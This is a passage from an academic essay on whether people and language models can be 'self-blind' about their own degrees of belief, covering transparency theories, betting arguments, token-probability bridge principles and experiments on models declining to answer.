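Dogramaci asks whether each of four theories of how people know their full beliefs could also explain how they know their credences. The theories differ a lot in how much blindness they allow.

If people detect their beliefs by an inner sense, that sense may or may not also detect credences, depending on how people happen to be built. Dogramaci compares being able to detect both to having the deluxe version of a scanner. A perfectly rational person could have the basic version. She would know what she believed but would have to infer how strongly she believed it.

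A constitutive theorist could say that having a credence of 0.7 in rain is partly a disposition to believe that one has that credence. Nobody with the credence could then lack the disposition, although something might stop them from forming the belief on a particular occasion. This seems too strong, since few people are disposed to believe that their credence in something is 0.86 rather than 0.85. A weaker version applies only to comparisons, so that being more confident of rain than of snow is partly a disposition to recognise that one is. Someone could then know the order of her credences but be badly wrong about their size. Dogramaci shows that a constitutive theory of credence is possible, but does not argue that it is true.

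The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that people know their own beliefs by interpreting themselves, with the same faculty they use to interpret others but with extra evidence, including the words that run through their heads. Dogramaci combines this with credal expressivism, on which a sentence such as "Ed is probably late" expresses a fairly high credence that Ed is late but doesn't describe the speaker, just as "Birds fly" expresses a belief but is about birds. A woman who catches herself thinking "There will probably be a war" then has evidence that her credence in war is high. She would remain blind to any credence she never put into words. Carruthers also warns that many motives besides belief affect what people say, even to themselves, so the evidence may mislead her.

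The last theory is transparency, which George relies on. It would let a person move from "There will probably be a war" to "I have a high degree of belief that there will be a war". Dogramaci leans towards this theory or Carruthers's, because ordinary talk about likelihood can be quite exact. Someone who says that a die is twice as likely to land on any number from 1 to 6 as on an even number reveals the ratio between two credences as well as their order. This works less well for credences that don't divide neatly, such as one's confidence in each side before a football match.

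### George and the coin

The obvious question for George is "How likely is it that it will rain?" In *Transparency and Partial Beliefs*, Tang argues that no reading of this question works in general. If "70% likely" means "I am 70% confident", or merely expresses that confidence, then the question isn't about the weather. So "likely" has to refer to an objective probability, and Tang considers the usual candidates.

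One is relative frequency, the share of cases in which something happens. Ida, a character in several of his examples, is 80% confident that the universe began with the Big Bang. The universe began only once, so she may think that there is no such frequency, or that it is either 0 or 1.

Objective chance makes sense for single events, but it fails for a different reason. Ida knows that a certain coin has either two heads or two tails, and she has no idea which. She is 50% confident that it will land heads, which seems reasonable. But she also knows that the chance of heads is either 0 or 1, so asking about the chance won't tell her that her credence is 0.5. George couldn't solve the problem by averaging the two possible chances, because he would have to weight them:

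$$\text{cr}(\text{heads}) = \text{cr}(\text{two heads})\times 1 + \text{cr}(\text{two tails})\times 0$$

The weights are themselves credences, so he would already need to know how confident he was about the type of coin.

The most promising candidate is epistemic probability, the degree to which a person's evidence supports a claim. Ida's evidence supports heads to degree 0.5, which matches her credence. Tang gives three kinds of case in which the two differ.

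People sometimes forget their evidence. Suppose that a fairly reliable friend once raised a man's confidence in a claim from 50% to 80%. The man has since forgotten the conversation, and his confidence has faded to 70%. If he now asks how strongly his evidence supports the claim, he has no basis for an answer. He could ask how vivid his memory seems, but then he would be introspecting.

On the usual understanding of epistemic probability, the evidence completely supports every mathematical truth. Ida is somewhat confident of a complicated mathematical statement, but she knows its epistemic probability must be 0 or 1.

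People can also be unsure what their evidence supports. Callum, a trainee doctor, can't tell whether test results suggest that a tumour is benign. A senior colleague looks at the same results and tells him how likely the tumour is to be benign, but a loud noise keeps him from hearing whether she said "very likely" or "very unlikely". He now thinks the evidence either strongly supports a benign tumour or strongly counts against one, but his own confidence stays at 50%.

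Tang accepts that Ida and Callum know their credences, and concludes that something other than transparency must explain how. But his cases suggest a way to detect George's self-blindness. If someone asks Callum how confident he is, he says "about fifty-fifty". George, in Callum's position and answering from the epistemic probability, would say "either very confident or very doubtful, and I don't know which". That answer would be good evidence of self-blindness, and such evidence was hard to find for full belief.

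George might do better to ask himself whether he would pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the tumour is benign, then 45 cents, and so on until he would refuse. His credence influences these decisions whether or not he knows what it is, so the price at which he stops is a clue to it. Nobody else can find out his credence by deciding what *they* would pay. But the method is rougher than looking out of the window. He has to know how he feels about money and gambling, and Dogramaci points out that even perfect knowledge of one's preferences and utilities fixes only the order of one's credences. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, adds that what people say they would bet can differ from what they are disposed to bet.

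Even when a question about the world gives the right sort of answer, it may not reveal the credence a person already had. *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* makes this point about full belief. Looking outward produces a new judgment, which may differ from the earlier belief. The man who forgot his conversation might search the evidence he still has, find nothing either way, and announce that he is 50% confident. That may be true of his new judgment while his old credence of 70% continues to guide what he does.

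### Whether a rational person can be wrong about their credences

By Shoemaker's definition, a self-blind person is rational, so blindness to credences would be impossible if rationality ruled out mistakes about them. Some philosophers have argued that rationality does rule them out, because a person who is wrong about her credences will accept bets that are certain to lose. Roush, who names Shoemaker among those she disagrees with, thinks this argument fails.

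Suppose Ann's credence in rain is 0.5 but she is certain that it is 0.9. She would pay almost a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if her credence is 0.9. The ticket can't pay while her credence is 0.5, so she seems to face a sure loss. Roush replies that Ann's credence is a contingent fact that she has wrong. Someone who bets on a covered coin, certain that it shows heads, will also lose money if it shows tails, but only through ignorance. A loss is a sign of irrationality only if it would follow however the facts turned out, and Ann would have won if her credence had been 0.9.

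This shows that a person can be badly wrong about her credences and still obey the laws of probability. It doesn't refute Shoemaker, whose idea of normal rationality also includes things like responding properly to reasons. But a defender of Shoemaker can't rule out blindness to credence just by citing the betting arguments for the laws of probability.

Doubt about one's own credences may cause a different kind of problem, which goes back to David Hume. Parent (2025) begins *Knowledge of One's Own Credences* with it. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.95 in some claim $p$ but is not certain that this is her credence. Parent argues that, by a standard rule for updating credences, her credence in $p$ should fall below 0.95. If she also doubts her estimate of that doubt, her credence in $p$ should fall further, and so on.

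The size of the fall depends on an extra assumption. Let $c$ be her credence in $p$, and suppose that she is 90% sure that $c$ is 0.95. The laws of probability require that

$$P(p) = 0.9 \times P(p \mid c = 0.95) + 0.1 \times P(p \mid c \neq 0.95)$$

If the two conditional probabilities are 0.95 and 0.5, the total is 0.905, so her doubt has lowered her credence by about five points. If both are 0.95, her doubt has no effect. Roush defends a principle that gives the second result in ordinary cases. Supposing that one has a certain credence in rain is no evidence about the weather, so it shouldn't change how likely one thinks rain is. A person who follows this principle can be very unsure of her own credences without becoming less sure of anything else.

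Parent's own solution is partial and uses a form of transparency. He argues that when a person says "The probability of $p$ is $n$" as if by reflex, the words express her own judgment as a matter of psychological law. He then applies Lewis's Principal Principle, which roughly requires a person's credence to match what she takes the objective chance to be. So if she is rational, her credence in $p$ is $n$, and hearing herself speak can give her reason to be certain that it is. The solution depends heavily on the psychological law. If a speaker could acquire the reflex of saying "95%" whatever she thought, this method would make her certain that she had a credence she didn't have.

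### "It's 90% likely, but I'm 50% confident"

Shoemaker's argument relied on the absurdity of "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is". The closest equivalent for credence is "$p$ is 90% likely, but I am 50% confident that $p$". Whether this is absurd depends on what "likely" means.

The sentence can be sensible if it refers to objective chance. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 90% of the time. A friend who saw the latest toss, and who is right nine times out of ten, says it landed tails. In 100 such tosses, about 90 would land heads, and the friend would wrongly call about nine of those tails. About ten would land tails, and the friend would correctly call about nine of those tails. So after hearing "tails", one should be 50% confident of heads, even though the chance of heads was 90%.

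If "likely" means "likely on my evidence", the sentence usually describes a failure of rationality, but the speaker may still know her own degree of belief very well. A nervous passenger could say that everything she knows makes a safe landing almost certain, but that she is only 70% confident of one. She would be accurately reporting a credence she disapproves of.

The sentence comes closest to Moore's when "$p$ is 90% likely" expresses the speaker's credence, because she then expresses a credence of 0.9 and immediately says that it is 0.5. In *Credence*, Moon and Jackson discuss a related sentence, in which a speaker says that Fred thinks rain is likely but isn't confident that it will rain. This sounds odd even though it is about someone else, whereas it isn't odd to say that oysters are edible but Fred doesn't believe it. They take this as some evidence that believing rain is likely is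 the same thing as being confident that it will rain, though they accept that the oddness could have another source.

In ordinary English, how confident someone is can differ from how likely they think something is. In an example from Goodman's *Degrees of confidence are not subjective probabilities*, a coach thinks that Petra will win a race against Quinn and Rita. It is natural to ask how likely the coach thinks it is that Quinn will win, but odd to ask how confident he is that Quinn will, because he doesn't think so. Goodman finds no such difference when a speaker has just offered an answer. If someone says that the capital of Spain is Madrid, "How confident are you?" and "How likely do you think that is?" are effectively the same question. The graded sentence should therefore sound worst when it is about the speaker's own answer.

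George would notice this and learn to give the same figure for both, but that only makes his two statements agree. His "90% confident" will be correct if he says "90% likely" because of the credence that guides his choices, but if the figure comes from somewhere else, repeating it won't make it a true report. The same could happen with full belief in principle, but a rational person who says "It's raining" and leaves the umbrella at home looks odd at once, whereas someone who says "90%" and acts as if the figure were 60% may do nothing noticeable for a long time.

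### If a credence is a belief about probability

On the usual view, a person who is 70% confident of rain and one who is 20% confident have different attitudes to the same proposition, that it will rain. Moon and Jackson defend a belief-first view, on which the two people believe different things. To be 70% confident of rain is to believe fully that rain is 70% likely. They use "likely" in an everyday sense, in which someone who hasn't yet worked out 567 × 123 can reasonably say that the answer is unlikely to be 69,741, even though it is. In this sense, Ida can believe that her mathematical statement is 60% likely even though its truth was never a matter of chance.

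Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, hold a similar view. For them, a credence is a belief about evidential probability, but the believer needn't think about evidence. They compare two children in different time zones who both believe that it's noon. Whether each child is right depends on their time zone, though neither child thinks about time zones.

Buchanan and Dogramaci apply this distinction to a case much like Callum's. A meteorologist knows that the data make rain either very likely or very unlikely, but also knows that a drug has impaired their ability to interpret the data. They say that the meteorologist has one belief about what the data support and another about how likely rain is, and that only the second, which is 50%, is the credence. Callum could say the same about the tumour. If this is right, asking "How likely is it?" gets the correct answer, and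 Tang's objection fails for at least some of his cases.

George could then ask himself whether rain is 70% likely and, if so, say "I believe that rain is 70% likely", which on this view reports his credence. Blindness to credence would be blindness to one kind of full belief, and no easier to imagine than blindness to any other kind. The view also affects which statements count as self-reports. A sincere "It's 70% likely to rain" would express the credence itself, as "It's raining" expresses a belief, and the speaker wouldn't need to look inward. "I'm 70% confident" would attribute the credence to the speaker, so a person could get the second statement wrong while getting the first right.

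Jackson coauthored a defense of the belief-first view, though she made clear that only one of the two coauthors held it, and she has since argued against it. *Why Credences Are Not Beliefs* (Jackson 2022) describes a mother whose daughter is telling her about a quarrel between two friends, Billy and Erica. The daughter says that Billy said that Erica said she knew he thought she was angry with him. The mother can only just understand this, and she is moderately confident that it's true. On the belief-first view, she must believe that it is moderately likely that Billy said that Erica said, and so on. But if the original proposition was at the limit of what she could grasp, this more complex one is beyond her. She would then have a credence without the supposedly identical belief.

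Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that we would normally describe the mother as thinking there's a fair chance that it's true, so the objection assumes that she can have the credence without that belief. Jackson admits that this mother might manage a small addition such as "not", but Jackson's argument needs only one possible person with a sharp limit, and such a person is hard to rule out.

*Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz, 2025) defends the general approach against a harder version of the coin case. Amy knows that the post office has delivered her package if and only if a prime number with about 25 million digits ends in 1 or 3. She knows the formula for the number, $2^{82{,}589{,}933}-1$, so her evidence already settles whether the package was delivered. A short calculation shows that the last digit is 1, but Amy hasn't done it. She would bet on the delivery at even odds,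 yet she thinks that its probability on her evidence is either 0 or 1.

Lennertz suggests that Amy *accepts* that the probability is 50% without believing it. People accept things for a particular purpose, as an engineer may use Newton's laws while knowing that they aren't exactly true. He leaves open whether this acceptance is a credence. If it is, a person's credence may change with the task, and a report made during one task could be wrong about the person's credence during another. If it isn't, Amy doesn't have a credence of 0.5, and she would be wrong to say she did, even though all her bets fit the statement.

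### What partial self-blindness means

Shoemaker's self-blind person has no first-person access to some kind of mental state. "Partial self-blindness" can mean something more limited in three respects.

| Sense | What the person lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| By kind of state | Access to credences, but not to full beliefs | She always knows whether she believes that it will rain, but has to study her own bets to learn how strongly |
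| By channel | Access through one form of report, but not through another | Her "likely" and "unlikely" follow her credences, but she says "95%" whenever anyone asks how confident she is |
| By degree | Some of the access that people normally have | Her stated confidence follows her credences, but only weakly |

Blindness by kind of state is the closest of these senses to Shoemaker's idea, and blindness by channel is the furthest from it. A woman whose use of "likely" follows her credences has a way to find out what they are, and her trouble with percentages could be a matter of habit or vocabulary. Her trouble is more like blindness if she can't use her words to correct her percentages. The senses can also combine, as when a person has only weak access to her credences, and only through words.

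People are imprecise about their credences too, so the definition has to allow for some error. Tang counts it as self-knowledge when someone whose confidence is exactly 99.85% knows only that it is roughly 99%. Buchanan and Dogramaci observe that people often can't tell which of two fairly high credences is higher, and suggest that there may be no fact about which is higher. Arthur Conan Doyle wrote that Sherlock Holmes was tall but not exactly how tall, so there is no fact about Holmes's exact height. Similarly, someone may think that rain is very likely without thinking that it is 86% likely. She can then say "80%" one day and "85%" the next without misreporting her credence, because it isn't precise.

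This suggests judging reports by what people can normally do, though it doesn't set a limit in percentage points. People can tell near-certainty from a toss-up, and they can rank credences that are far apart. A man with credences of 50%, 70% and 90% who reports 60%, 65% and 85% is just being imprecise. If he reports 95% for all three, and keeps doing so across many questions, ordinary imprecision doesn't explain it. A single bad report isn't enough, since anyone can misjudge their confidence once. But even when a credence is vague, some reports of it are wrong, because a person who thinks rain is somewhat more likely than not is mistaken if she says she is 99% sure of it.

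## Are token probabilities degrees of belief?

A language model can be self-blind about its credences only if it has some. Researchers who test whether models report their confidence faithfully usually use token probabilities, or agreement among sampled answers, as proxies for credences. Keeling and Street question this step. They argue that researchers mean it literally when they attribute confidence to models, and that models may well have credences, although the evidence is inconclusive. Even if models have credences, these proxies may not track them.

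### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

"The model is 80% confident" might not describe a mental state. It might mean only that the model gives some token a probability of 80%, but Keeling and Street point out that researchers attribute confidence in all sorts of claims, not just claims about which token comes next. Or it might mean that a researcher can get a useful number out of the model, whatever the number reflects. That reading doesn't fit the aims of researchers who want models to be honest about themselves. Lin and colleagues, for instance, warned that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. The warning makes sense only if a well-calibrated number can differ from the model's own confidence.

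Even taken literally, "credence" has two readings. Mentalists hold that credences are real psychological states which, together with utilities, cause behaviour. Behaviourists, who are common in economics, treat credences as constructs. On their view, if an agent's choices meet certain conditions, an observer can describe the agent as maximising expected utility with a particular set of credences, and having those credences is just being describable in this way.

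Keeling and Street choose the mentalist reading because it fits what researchers do. A behaviourist would look for consistent patterns of choice, but these researchers cite stated confidence and the frequencies of answers. They also hope to use credences to explain how a model processes a question, which a construct derived from its choices couldn't do. Self-blindness requires the mentalist reading too, because on the behaviourist reading there is no inner state that a report could get wrong.

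It is harder to show that models have such states. Because models learn to imitate human language, Keeling and Street set aside what models write about themselves and look for abilities that credences would best explain. For example, a model can move around a simulated space using text commands and then describe the layout, perhaps because it has internal states that correspond to degrees of confidence about the space. But it may just be relying on statistical patterns in text.

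Probes provide somewhat better evidence. A probe is a small statistical model trained to extract information from a network's internal activity, and some probes can classify the sentences a model is processing as true or false with better-than-chance accuracy. Keeling and Street reply that information about truth needn't be belief. If a model had desires that were stronger for true claims, a probe could succeed by detecting those desires. And a state that only marked claims as true or false wouldn't be a credence, because credences come in degrees.

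### From "Yes" to a credence

Token probabilities attach to tokens, and credences attach to propositions. To get from one to the other, a researcher needs what Keeling and Street call a bridge principle. They consider three and reject them all. Suppose that someone asks a model "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and that the next token has these invented probabilities:

| Yes | yes | No | probably | triangle |
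|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 5% |

The simple principle identifies the model's credence in a proposition $X$ with the probability of "Yes" after a prompt $s_X$ that asks whether $X$ is true:

$$cr(X) = P(\text{Yes} \mid s_X) = 0.50$$

This ignores "yes", which means the same thing. The additive principle therefore sums over the set $A$ of all tokens that affirm $X$:

$$cr(X) = \sum_{t \in A} P(t \mid s_X) = 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60$$

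Applied to the denial, the same method gives 0.15, so the two credences add up to only 0.75. The rest of the probability is on tokens that neither affirm nor deny the claim. "Triangle" expresses no view about Fincher, so it shouldn't lower the model's confidence that he directed the film. The normalised principle leaves such tokens out by dividing by the total for affirmations and denials, where $D$ is the set of tokens that deny $X$:

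$$cr(X) = \frac{\sum_{t \in A} P(t \mid s_X)}{\sum_{t \in A} P(t \mid s_X) + \sum_{t \in D} P(t \mid s_X)} = \frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.15} = 0.80$$

But this discards "probably" along with "triangle", although "probably" does express an attitude to the claim. If a model gave "probably" 99% and "Yes" 1%, its credence would come out as 100%, even though it would hedge almost every time.

Adding "probably" to the formula raises another problem, because it introduces a second scale. The 20% is the chance that the model writes the word, while the word expresses a confidence of perhaps 70%. One could count "Yes" as 1, "probably" as 0.7 and "No" as 0, and weight each by its probability, which gives an average of 0.78. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the two scales, and the values used here are arbitrary. For example, "Yes" counts as 1, but people say "yes" both when they are certain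 and when they are only fairly sure.

Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend the normalised ratio and deliberately leave out hedged answers. They think a model's hedges ought to match its credence, and that experiments should determine whether they do. If the hedges helped to define the credence, part of the match would be true by definition. This is a good reason to keep the two apart when testing self-knowledge. But keeping them apart doesn't solve the case of the model that nearly always answers "probably", where the ratio depends on the 1% of answers least typical of the model.

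Keeling and Street raise a further objection that applies to any bridge principle. A model can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", even though the questions mean the same thing. If the ratio is 80% after one and 70% after the other, there is no reason to base the principle on one question rather than the other.

### Evidence without an exact formula

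All three principles say that a credence *equals* some function of token probabilities. Token probabilities may still be good evidence of credence even though these principles fail. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is a good guide to the temperature because it rises and falls with it, even though the two aren't equal and the height also depends on the width of the tube. The principles also barely differ when a model gives nearly all its probability to plain answers. With 90% on "Yes", 5% on "yes", 4% on "No" and 1% on everything else, they give credences of 90%, 95% and 96%.

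Physicists know why mercury expands in a thermometer, but Keeling and Street think a similar explanation is missing for models. They make the point about sampling, where the share of samples that agree depends on settings that have nothing to do with the model's credences. These settings include temperature and the threshold $p$ in top-p sampling, in which the program draws only from the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability exceeds $p$. If three answers have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and the threshold is 50%, only the first answer ever appears, and the model looks certain. Researchers can avoid both distortions by using the temperature from training, usually 1, and a threshold of 100%. But that only recovers the token probabilities, and Keeling and Street still want a reason to think that these reflect credences.

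Human reports don't exactly match people's credences either. Keeling and Street object that sampling makes the number a model states a matter of chance, but they accept that people's reports also vary around their credences. Repeating the question reduces this kind of error, though it can't remove a constant bias. Bets are also an imperfect measure, since what a person will pay for a ticket depends partly on how they feel about money and risk.

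People also break the laws of probability. In the conjunction fallacy, they judge that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is on its own. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that psychologists don't conclude from this that people are incapable of judging such probabilities, and argue that similar failures in models needn't show that the models lack mental states. This is fair, but we can treat people's odd answers as mistakes because we already have strong reasons to think that people have credences. Whether models have them is part of the dispute. If a defender could explain away every inconsistent answer, no evidence would count against the claim that models have credences.

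Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, devised a test that could show the claim to be false. They treat a credence as a hidden quantity that each answer measures imperfectly. They asked nine models 16 questions about every case in three sets of 500: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. One decision question told the model to act if the probability was above a third, and another offered a bet that would win two points or lose one, which breaks even at the same probability.

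Smolin and Wilder then fitted one number to each case and checked whether the number they inferred from some answers predicted the others. It did for the most capable models, with scores of about 0.80 to 0.95 on a measure that generalises AUROC. Adding a second hidden number didn't detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

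This is good evidence that strong models have credences in something like the behaviourist sense. Smolin and Wilder don't try to settle whether a real belief lies behind the pattern. They also didn't measure token probabilities, so their result doesn't support the idea that those are the credences. If anything, it favours the view that the credence is the number the model states.

But their method can miss one kind of error. It uses the stated probability to set the scale of the hidden number, so if a model inflated every probability it stated, its beliefs would seem inflated too. The inflation would show only in the model's decisions, because it would tend to act at the wrong threshold. Smolin and Wilder chart the thresholds of three models. The most capable, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the thresholds in its instructions, which suggests that it inflated its stated probabilities very little.

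Another of their experiments complicates the objection about wording. They had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers on a case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. Keeling and Street presume that a model's credences would be fixed in its weights, the numbers it learned in training. But a credence may instead depend on both the model and the text it is working from, in which case two prompts can produce different credences rather than different measurements of the same one. This doesn't answer the objection when two questions mean the same thing, because the change in wording gives the model no reason to change its credence.

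### Predicting what people write

A base model's token probabilities could be accurate even if the model had no credences about the world. The logarithmic penalty trains it to predict text. After an exam question, it estimates which answer the text will give. Published answers to exam questions are mostly right, so a good forecast of the text is also a good forecast of the truth. On this explanation, a probability of 70% for option B means only that texts like this one continue with B about 70% of the time.

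The findings on base models fit this explanation well. Nakkiran and colleagues describe the calibration they study as one way to measure how close a model's distribution is to the distribution behind its training text. The explanation can also account for Kadavath and colleagues' good results on questions about common misconceptions, even though the popular answer to those questions is wrong. People who write multiple-choice questions usually mark the true answer as correct, so a model that predicts what such writers do would also get them right.

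The explanation predicts errors wherever people's writing is a poor guide to the facts. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, cite evidence that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely bother to mention that a banana is yellow. Wagner and Abend's main argument is that people who read confidence off token probabilities confuse three things. Take a coin that lands heads 70% of the time:

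| Task | Ideal probability of "heads" as the next word |
|---|---|
| Continue a text about a toss | However often writers of such texts report heads |
| Guess a toss that nobody has seen | 100%, since always guessing heads is right most often |
| Report the probability of heads | None in particular, since the answer to write is "70%" |

A base model does the first task, and tuning for good responses pushes a model towards the second. Wagner and Abend conclude that researchers make a "category error" when they compare a tuned model's token probabilities with its accuracy, so probabilities that exceed accuracy aren't a failure of calibration. They make the same criticism of Yona and colleagues, who used agreement among samples to measure a model's internal confidence. A model that has one best guess at someone's date of birth should give that date every time, however unsure it is.

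If Wagner and Abend are right, much of the evidence that models misreport their credences comes from comparing the reports with the wrong thing. A poor statement of confidence would still be a defect, but they attribute it to limited knowledge or reasoning. It wouldn't show that the model had a better figure that it couldn't access.

Their argument describes the goal of training, which actual models don't reach. If a tuned model gave its best guess a probability of 100% on every question, the probabilities couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But in Kumaran and colleagues' tests of four tuned models, token probabilities still partly indicated which answers were right. So tuned models retain something that varies with the chance of being right, although it needn't be a credence.

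The claim that a model "only predicts text" also doesn't show that it lacks beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, object that a system's goal doesn't determine how the system reaches it. People evolved to keep track of the truth because it helped them leave descendants, even though natural selection didn't favour true beliefs for their own sake. A network might likewise keep track of the truth because it helps predict text.

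Grzankowski and colleagues add that an explanation based on prediction can replace a mental one only if the two compete. A network could learn to reason in order to predict the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", so the fact that it predicts the next word doesn't rule out that it reasons. They do think the two explanations compete for conscious experience, because training text contains many reports of experiences, which could plausibly explain why models produce such reports. Training text also contains many phrases such as "I'm 90% sure", so the same doubt arises about stated confidence.

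Prediction and credence could work together. Suppose that a model has a credence $c$ that B is the right answer to a question with two options, and expects the writer of the text to get such questions right with probability $r$. It should then give B the probability

$$P(\text{text says B}) = cr + (1-c)(1-r)$$

If a network's credence in an answer is 80%, the token probability is 80% when the text looks like a perfect answer key, 74% when the writer is right nine times in ten, and 56% when the writer is right six times in ten. The token probability would then be evidence of the credence but not equal to it, and it would change with the prompt while the credence stayed the same. But a network that had only learned how often each answer appears in each kind of text could produce the same figures, and the difference would lie in how it arrived at them.

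Hofweber and colleagues think that a base model wouldn't have beliefs even if it built a picture of the world. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas imagining something false isn't a mistake. They argue that a base model's internal states are defective only if they lead to bad predictions of text, so a false picture of the world that helped the model predict text wouldn't be defective. Tuning can change this if it rewards truthful answers, because the states are then supposed to be true.

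This would be a problem for the self-blindness comparison, because the base models, which often have the best-calibrated probabilities, would have no beliefs to be blind to. The tuned models could have beliefs, but their training rewards good answers rather than accurate probabilities. However, Hofweber and colleagues' argument about base models may also rule out beliefs in animals, since natural selection tolerates false beliefs that help an animal survive. They also admit that human ratings reward what the raters believe to be true, which may not be true.

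### What an internal state must do to count as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that researchers can settle these questions from behaviour alone. Researchers usually measure a person's confidence with real payments, but a model can't receive money and may not care about it. Smolin and Wilder's bets were hypothetical. But researchers can inspect and alter every part of a network, which they can't do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four requirements for counting an internal state as belief-like, and a state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

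The first is accuracy, meaning that the state should usually be right about things the model ought to know. Otherwise it couldn't help explain the model's success. Accuracy isn't enough by itself, because on any practical test set, truth correlates with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier retested a probe that was over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so it had probably picked up something other than truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also warns that its own probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

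The second requirement is coherence. The state should roughly obey the laws of probability, cover combinations of claims such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French", and stay the same when only the wording changes. Keeling and Street's objection about wording also applies here, but as a matter of degree. Token probabilities for free-form answers do badly, since they changed greatly with the prompt in Kim and Kang's tests. Stated confidence also has trouble, since *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research suggesting that models can't report their credences in a way that satisfies the basic axioms of probability.

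The third requirement, uniformity, is that researchers can read the state in the same way whatever the subject. The reason is partly practical, because a method that works only for statements about cities can't reveal what a model believes about medicine. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence that models don't meet this requirement. In one study, the pattern of activity that separated true sentences from false ones seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about the same cities.

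Their list leaves out stability over time, which they think is too poorly understood to require. Hofweber and colleagues, however, assume that a stronger belief is harder to give up. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a link of this kind in four families of models, using claims about city locations, medical treatments and the meanings of words. A belief's probability predicted a meaningful part of its stability, but not all. This gap doesn't count against calling the probability a credence, since credence and stability can also differ in people. Someone who is 50% sure that a fair coin will land heads may be very hard to move from 50%.

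The last requirement, use, is that the model relies on the state, together with other information, to work out what to write. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. Suppose researchers alter its internal activity so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model then picks the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state as a belief.

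An answer's token probability can't meet this requirement, because it is computed at the end of a step and the program passes on only the token it picks. Later steps can use the network's earlier internal activity, through a mechanism called attention, but not the final probabilities. If a model has a credence that Fincher directed Fight Club, that credence must be an earlier state of the network that helps produce the 90% probability on his letter and may or may not also affect the number the model states.

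## Which signal guides what the model does

If a credence is a state that guides choice, researchers can look for a language model's credences by giving it a choice that should depend on how sure it is. They can then check whether the choice follows the token probability, the stated confidence or both. Two studies led by researchers at Google DeepMind do this by letting the model choose whether to answer a question. In both studies, each signal predicts the choice, which complicates the case both for and against self-blindness.

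### Choosing whether to answer

Kumaran and colleagues' calibration results for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B came from the first phase of a four-phase experiment. The questions were from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. In this phase the models couldn't decline to answer, and nothing in the prompt suggested that they could do so later. The researchers therefore had both confidence measures before the choice they wanted to predict, which was whether a model would decline to answer.

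In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, declining to answer. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions and got 69% of the rest right, compared with 64% of the full set in the first phase. DeepSeek declined 82% and got 77% of the rest right, up from 68%. The models were therefore somewhat selective about which questions they declined.

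The researchers then modelled the chance of declining as

$$P(\text{decline}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C$ is the token probability of the model's first-phase answer, corrected with a fitted temperature. $D$ is how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the options shuffled. When $C$ rose by 10 points, GPT-4o's chance of declining fell by about 12 points. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%, though their published coefficients for a regression on confidence alone imply 56%. Their estimates for the other models are 38% for Gemma, 68% for Qwen and 74% for DeepSeek.

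A model might also decline because a question looks hard, without using any internal signal of confidence. To check this, the researchers added the difficulty score, a measure of how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text, and ten numbers that summarised the question's wording. In GPT-4o, token probability had about ten times the effect of any of these. But the ten numbers captured only 23% of the variation in the researchers' measure of wording, so the model could still have relied on a cue those numbers missed.

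Stated confidence also predicted the choice. The table shows how well different sets of predictors fit the models' decisions, measured by pseudo-$R^2$, where 0 means no better than assuming the models decline at a constant rate. The controls are the three alternatives just described.

| Model | Controls only | Controls and token probability | Controls and stated confidence | All of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
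| Gemma 3 27B | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 0.044 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.034 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

In all four models, adding either signal improved a prediction that already used the other. Stated confidence was worse than the other signal at predicting which answers were right, but roughly as good at predicting which questions the model would decline.

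The token probabilities did this well only after the temperature correction. With raw probabilities, the figure for GPT-4o was 0.063, barely above the controls. Kumaran and colleagues say the difference isn't an artefact of scale, because it remained after they standardised both versions. But standardising only shifts and stretches a variable, which never changes how well a logistic regression fits. The raw probabilities of an overconfident model bunch up near 100% and the correction spreads them out, so scale could still explain much of the difference.

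### Steering and instructed thresholds

In the third phase, the researchers altered Gemma's internal activity to test whether confidence causes the choice. They took 25 questions on which the model's best answer had a much higher probability than declining, and 25 on which the margin was small. They subtracted the average activity on the second group from the average on the first to get a direction. They then added this direction to, or subtracted it from, the activity at the end of the prompt on 500 other questions.

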